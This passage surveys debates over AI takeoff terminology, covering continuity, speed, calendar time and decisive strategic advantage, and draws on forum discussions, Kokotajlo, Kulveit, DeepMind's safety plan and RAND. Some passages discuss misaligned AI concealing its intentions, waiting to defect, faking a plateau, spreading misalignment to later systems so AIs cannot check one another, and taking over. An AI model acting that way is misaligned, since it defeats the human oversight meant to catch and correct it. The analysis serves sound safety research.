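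One commenter thought the rifle example did not distinguish between two kinds of concentration. In the first, each country has only one or two AI systems, and one country's are much better. In the second, each country's economy uses many systems, and one country's are better on average, which is more like the industrial revolution. The commenter expected countries in the second case to trade and negotiate as well as fight. Barnett could not see how the first case would arise without a discontinuity, because AI is expensive to train but easy to copy. The commenter answered that most computing power goes into running AI rather than training it. If that remains true, a rival may be able to copy a system but not afford to run many copies.

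Kokotajlo (2019) extends the argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a three-year lead equals about 30 years of progress at the old rate. If it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months does. Countries have used 30-year leads to dominate others. A leading project could preserve its lead partly by keeping its innovations to itself.

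The argument holds only if secrets don't also leak ten times faster. That seems doubtful, since AI might also make it easier to steal or rediscover a rival's methods. Kokotajlo later said in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the key arguments was "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The rifle example doesn't depend on that argument, and it is enough to show that continuity alone does not prevent a decisive advantage.

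### Which definition bears on which decision

A forum post from June 2020 approaches the definitions through three planning questions. It treats a break in the trend, the steepness of the curve and calendar time as separate things.

The first question is whether people will see advanced AI coming in time to respond, and continuous progress does not always help with this. A sudden jump would itself be a warning, though perhaps too late. Steep but unbroken progress might also alarm people, because the world would visibly be in upheaval. Slow, steady progress could give the least warning, since people might get used to each change.

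People's ability to correct mistakes during the transition depends more directly on calendar time than on continuity. If the transition takes a few weeks, governments and researchers will struggle to react, even if progress is continuous. Continuity helps in a different way, because AI systems almost as capable as the newest ones would already exist and, if people can trust them, could do a great deal of safety research quickly.

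The third question is whether one actor will get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. A discontinuity at or just before AGI would probably give one actor such a lead, but a much earlier discontinuity would matter little. If progress is continuous but quick, the post's answer is "maybe", because a company or government can keep its work secret for at least a few months. If progress is continuous and slow, the answer is "probably not", because rivals would have AI that is nearly as powerful. This last answer is hard to reconcile with the rifle example, where countries kept a large advantage through decades of gradual improvement, so locality needs to be forecast separately.

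These answers do not depend directly on world output. Output matters more for judging what sort of world a plan must work in, which was Christiano's original concern.

Barnett thought continuity also affected how to make AI safe. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, might behave well while it is weak and turn against people once they can no longer modify it. If AI ability could suddenly leap ahead, developers would have to get its goals right the first time. Under continuous takeoff, Barnett argued, they could more or less deal with misaligned systems as they appear, because each new one would be only slightly more capable than those monitoring it. He expected failures to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, than a sudden takeover. He therefore thought researchers should concentrate on problems that nobody can solve as they come up.

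A commenter objected that a weak system has no reason to turn against people if it would lose. It could wait and try to make later systems misaligned too. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, most systems will eventually be misaligned, and people could not rely on them to catch one another.

Barnett replied that some systems would try and fail before any succeeded, and that developers would learn from those failures, though he was not recommending this approach as a standard for safety. He would count a system that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded. But if successful hiding counts as a successful defection, the first one may come before people have noticed any failure. In comments on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would not act at all, for fear of being caught.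 Its visible behavior could change all at once even if its abilities grew smoothly.

Another commenter pointed out that misaligned systems too weak to take over would still mostly follow instructions, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to deploy them even after discovering the misalignment. Each deployment would add only a little risk, but together the systems might become powerful enough to take control.

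Barnett's claim also depends on calendar time, which he considered less important than continuity. To fix problems as they appear, developers need enough time to find the cause of a failure and change their methods before the next, more capable system arrives. One commenter feared that even a continuous takeoff could leave them less than a year.

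## How "smooth" and "gradual" came into use, and what people say now

Commenters on Christiano's essay objected to his phrase "slow takeoff". One reader said it brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades, if not centuries, and society has had time to adjust. Christiano, however, was describing a few years of upheaval. In the same discussion, Raymond Arnold, who posts on LessWrong as Raemon, suggested "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

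Raemon used "sharp" to mean that the curve of progress changes shape once AI gains certain abilities, such as deciding for itself what to learn or designing a better AGI. Such a curve has a bend but no gap, and he wasn't sure that it differed from a hyperbola. Christiano asked why those abilities wouldn't also improve little by little. Raemon then granted, in the same comment that proposed the two words, that the key disagreement had nothing to do with smooth versus sharp.

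The origin of "continuous" is less clear. In *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Barnett said he had inverted Grace's definition of a discontinuity and borrowed the word from an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* credits Christiano's 2018 essay instead. Christiano's own label was "slow", but commenters on the essay, including Raemon, wrote about "continuous takeoff". Barnett probably defined a phrase that was already in use.

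By 2020 some of Barnett's readers preferred "gradual" or "incremental" to "continuous", because they thought those words more accurate mathematically. In mathematics, a function is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as desired by making the change in its input small enough. A continuous curve can still be almost vertical. For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−1600t)), with t in years, is continuous but climbs from 10% to 90% of its full height in about a day.

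*Continuous takeoff is a bad name* adds that continuity in this strict sense has little to do with whether anyone can predict the curve. An S-shaped curve is continuous, but its early part doesn't reveal where it will level off, while a staircase with equal steps is discontinuous and very easy to extend. The post describes both Christiano and Yudkowsky as expecting progress in steps that arrive at random, with Christiano's small and frequent and Yudkowsky's large and rare. If small steps are worth 1 point each and come 100 times a decade on average, and large steps are worth 100 points and come once a decade on average, both produce an average of 100 points a decade. But the standard deviation is 10 points with small steps and 100 with large ones, and with large steps there is a 37% chance of no progress in a given decade.

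The post's preferred replacements are "historical" and "ahistorical". These fit Barnett's definition better than his own word does, because his test was whether the past is a good guide, but "historical takeoff" also sounds like a takeoff that has already happened.

"Gradualism" came out of discussions between Yudkowsky, Christiano and others that MIRI published in late 2021, one of which has the word in its title. A later summary, written for a contest at UC Berkeley, contrasted it with "catastrophism", the expectation of an abrupt change around human-level AI. "Catastrophism" is easy to mistake for the expectation of a disaster. In April 2022 another post proposed replacing "slow" and "fast" with "gradual" and "sudden", but it kept Christiano's output-doubling test as the definition. So "gradual" could now mean either a curve that is never very steep or a particular order of doublings in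 economic output.

### Why "slow" might be sooner

Raemon (2024) returned to the subject in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* because people were still using the term "slow takeoff." He had long assumed that it meant a takeoff that took more calendar time, and he expected policymakers to make the same mistake. He offered to bet that this confusion would have real consequences.

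His title refers to the possibility that a smooth takeoff finishes first, because AI would help with AI research from early on, whereas in a sharp takeoff it contributes little until near the end. The April 2022 post had made a similar argument by treating progress as the rate of research multiplied by time. Suppose superintelligence takes 100 units of research and people produce 5 units a year. If AI is no help until the end, this takes 20 years. If AI raises research output by 20% every year, the total passes 100 in the ninth year.

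The comparison assumes that superintelligence requires the same amount of research either way. Someone who thinks every improvement in AI is hard to find can consistently expect a gradual takeoff far in the future, while someone who thinks explosive growth needs only modest abilities can expect a sudden one soon.

Raemon's post is a little muddled about time, since it treats a longer takeoff as roughly the same thing as long timelines. One reader read it twice and then asked whether "slow" and "fast" meant "far away" and "soon". Another had always taken "fast" to describe the slope of the curve, and suggested combining "rapid" or "gradual" takeoff with "soon" or "late" onset. This seems clearer than any single pair of terms because it has a separate word for the timeline.

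Raemon was happy with either smooth and sharp or soft and hard. He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubted that people would stick to words with so many syllables. Since he hadn't won agreement on a term beforehand, he ran a poll in the comments, where readers could add their own suggestions. It came to include nine pairs:

- smooth/sharp
- predictable/unpredictable
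- long/short
- long duration/short duration
- continuous/discontinuous
- soft/hard
- fast/slow
- gradual/hard
- gradual/abrupt

One commenter described smooth or gradual against sharp or abrupt as the leading terms at that point.

One commenter did not think the leading terms were an improvement, because "soft", "smooth" and "gradual" still suggest that ordinary people could follow events and keep control, when the same scenario might look very abrupt to them. The commenter added that an AI improving itself in secret also progresses in small steps, but nothing outside the AI matters much to the process, and so proposed "external" and "internal" takeoff. Raemon replied that using those words meant assuming too much about the mechanism, and that people shouldn't fight too hard over what a term implies.

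Another commenter thought people had come to confuse "smooth" and "gradual" with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. A smooth scaling law doesn't show which point on the curve will transform the economy. Smooth scaling may even be evidence against Christiano's picture, because laboratories could improve models faster than businesses can put them to use. The commenter's example was OpenAI's o1, which was already at "PhD level" in many fields but seemed likely to be obsolete before it replaced much human work.

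That commenter suggested asking whether "economic takeoff" comes before "atomic takeoff", in which an AI does something physically drastic, such as releasing an engineered virus. Both sides expect the drastic stage eventually, but they disagree about whether AI will transform the economy first. That question is much closer than smoothness to what Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

### Naming a start, an end and a duration

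Any pair of opposites also leaves out most of what people want to know. One commenter noted that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. The commenter preferred to name a start and an end, then estimate the time between them, and chose to start when AI becomes capable enough to alarm senior people in government and end when a group of AI systems working together could take over the world if they tried. Governments could take unprecedented action during this period, so its length matters to anyone planning such action. But the length depends on who is in government as well as on AI, and some people think AI will never reach the end point.

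A reply to Raemon's poll separated six properties of a takeoff:

- how long it takes to get from the first AI that could transform the world to AI that is superhuman in general
- how long it takes to get from huge effects on the world, such as much faster economic growth, to very superhuman AI
- how far the acceleration depends on better hardware and more energy, rather than on software alone
- whether progress comes from many small innovations and steady scaling or from a few large ones
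- whether anyone can predict it
- whether developers can build models at every level of ability in between

The writer cared most about the first of these and thought "smooth" did not capture it. Suppose the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10^34. If the computing power used in training quadrupled annually, progress could be perfectly smooth and still get from one to the other in about ten months. Since both amounts are enormous, the takeoff might also be far in the future, which would make it smooth and short, with long timelines. Raemon at first doubted that the distinction mattered, but became less sure of that as he thought about it.

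Another commenter wanted to add how quickly AI improves relative to people. If people can learn from AI systems and use them to keep up, a takeoff that would look abrupt today might not seem so to those living through it.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, uses named milestones. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), an "automated coder" can replace all the programmers at a leading AI project, and a "superhuman AI researcher" makes all the project's human researchers obsolete. A superintelligence is better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised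 them partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

These forecasts are much easier to check than a prediction of "fast takeoff", but their endpoints vary. In a 2026 update, another member of the group estimated the time from automated coder to AI that only matches top human experts at nearly everything, which is a smaller advance. The update also specified that the forecasts are for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. As with Bostrom's bands, a duration alone doesn't show whether progress was steady along the way, though the milestones in between give some indication.

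### Continuous relative to what?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, applied the idea of continuity beyond takeoff in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). Kulveit distinguishes a true jump from a change that is very steep but continuous, and thinks people's intuitions about which to expect underlie many of their disagreements about AI safety. The same question applies to how general an AI's reasoning is, how well it can deceive people, and whether alignment methods that work on weak systems carry over to strong ones. If these things change continuously, there will be intermediate systems, such as a model that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. Developers could test for deception throughout training and stop when they see it growing.

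One commenter imagined a new algorithm that reaches the level of a preschooler on its first day of training and superintelligence on its second. This would be continuous by Kulveit's definition, but the commenter thought it would bring none of the benefits of continuity. Kulveit answered that developers could still stop training partway if they had set up fast enough oversight. Another reader worried that the AI might fake a plateau until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Kulveit agreed that continuity does not imply safety, and thought people might end up powerless even if they aligned every human-level system.

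Kulveit also noticed that continuity depends on what is on the horizontal axis. The jump from earlier Go programs to AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller when ability is plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of time. Conversely, if an AI improves itself on a fixed set of computers, a plot of its ability against computing power shows a vertical line, even if its ability rises continuously over time.

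Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on this choice of axis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "approximate continuity" as one of five core assumptions. (Barnett got the word from the newsletter of Rohin Shah, the first author.) They assume that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. If AI becomes expert at machine learning research, they see a significant chance of a large jump over time. Their assumption would still hold, because the amount of research effort would have jumped too.

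A growth model that they discuss shows how this works:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort going into it. β measures how much harder further progress becomes as software improves, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and θ is a constant. If λ = 1 and β = 1/2, efficiency rises roughly with the square of all the research effort so far, whoever supplies it. Plotted against that effort, it is a smooth and unremarkable curve. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency goes to infinity after about three years and five months.

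Growth in this model is hyperbolic whenever λ/β is greater than 1. The example uses a ratio of 2, which is fairly high. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, where the data are best. They also cite less certain estimates for other fields, and the median of those estimates is above 1.

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents, so it could call the same explosion a very large discontinuity if earlier progress had been exponential, while Shah and colleagues can call it continuous. Their definition suits a company that wants to test its safety methods on each new system before building a more powerful one. Continuity in this sense doesn't guarantee enough time for the testing, and they accept that AI would have to do much of the safety work if progress accelerated. They can also tolerate some surprises, as long as these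 are not too large, frequent or general. A sudden improvement in one narrow skill is less worrying because the model's other weaknesses would still limit what it could do.

### Where the terms still run together

The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook, separates four properties in its section *Takeoff*: speed, continuity, homogeneity (how similar the different AI systems are to one another) and polarity (the old question of locality). It reproduces four curves that Martin and Eth drew in 2021, one for each combination of slow or fast with continuous or discontinuous. The fast continuous curve gets steadily steeper without a break, while the slow discontinuous one has sudden jumps in otherwise modest progress.

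The text distinguishes slow from fast takeoff less clearly than the curves do. It describes slow takeoff as gradual improvement over "months or years", the range that Bostrom called moderate. It also says that slow takeoffs typically show linear or exponential growth, and that fast ones show faster than exponential growth. By that standard, an AI whose ability doubled every day would be taking off slowly, because its growth would be exponential. The text does warn that people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

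At the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, use "takeoff" for the speed at which AI gains capabilities and "diffusion" for the speed at which those capabilities transform the economy and society. This puts Christiano's output test mostly under diffusion. It also makes room for people who expect AGI soon but think that regulation, manufacturing and slow-moving organizations will delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later. (Language models did most of the drafting, under the direction of the human researchers, so some of the word choices may be theirs.)

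Sarma and colleagues at RAND use "discontinuity" more broadly than AI Impacts does. They count plateaus as well as breakthroughs, because both make forecasts based on past trends wrong. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, they would call that a discontinuity, but AI Impacts would not.
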